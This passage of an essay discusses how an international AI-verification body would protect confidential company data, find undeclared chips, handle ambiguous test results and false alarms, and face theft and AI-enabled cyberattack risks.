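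A more lasting problem is that commitments protect only what owners declare. The body would also have to look for undeclared chips, using satellite images, informants and intelligence from governments. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. The body could not leave its tips and suspicions with the company under investigation, so it would have to keep them secret by ordinary means. Such records are much like the IAEA papers that Iran obtained.

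### The case that it could not

Opponents can point out that the body's members would include the governments most capable of stealing from it, and that those governments might also nominate its staff and make its equipment. The body would also have to prevent every theft, since a company cannot make a stolen model secret again.

Attackers are also improving. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. An international body that needed its members to approve every budget might take longer than that to replace its computers.

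In the same letter, however, the companies wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A new body with a small, simple network would be well placed to use them. Its security also would not have to be perfect, as long as stealing the data from it was not much easier than stealing it from the companies.

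That reply is weaker during a dispute. When a test gives an unclear result, Baker and colleagues suggest that the body first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and if necessary let more people see the company's secrets. The company's own employees would look first, but the body's inspectors might eventually have to read the code themselves, which would break the promise of confidentiality.

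False alarms could make this happen often. Commenters on Cankaya's draft warned that AI programs used to spot forbidden activity would flag many innocent cases. The body would then have to investigate companies that had done nothing wrong or start ignoring alarms, in which case it could miss a real violation.

A treaty could reduce the damage by specifying in advance who may see what at each stage and which evidence justifies moving to the next. It could also let a company shut down the suspect computers instead of revealing its code. This would protect the secret and stop any ongoing violation on those machines, but the body might never learn whether a violation had occurred.
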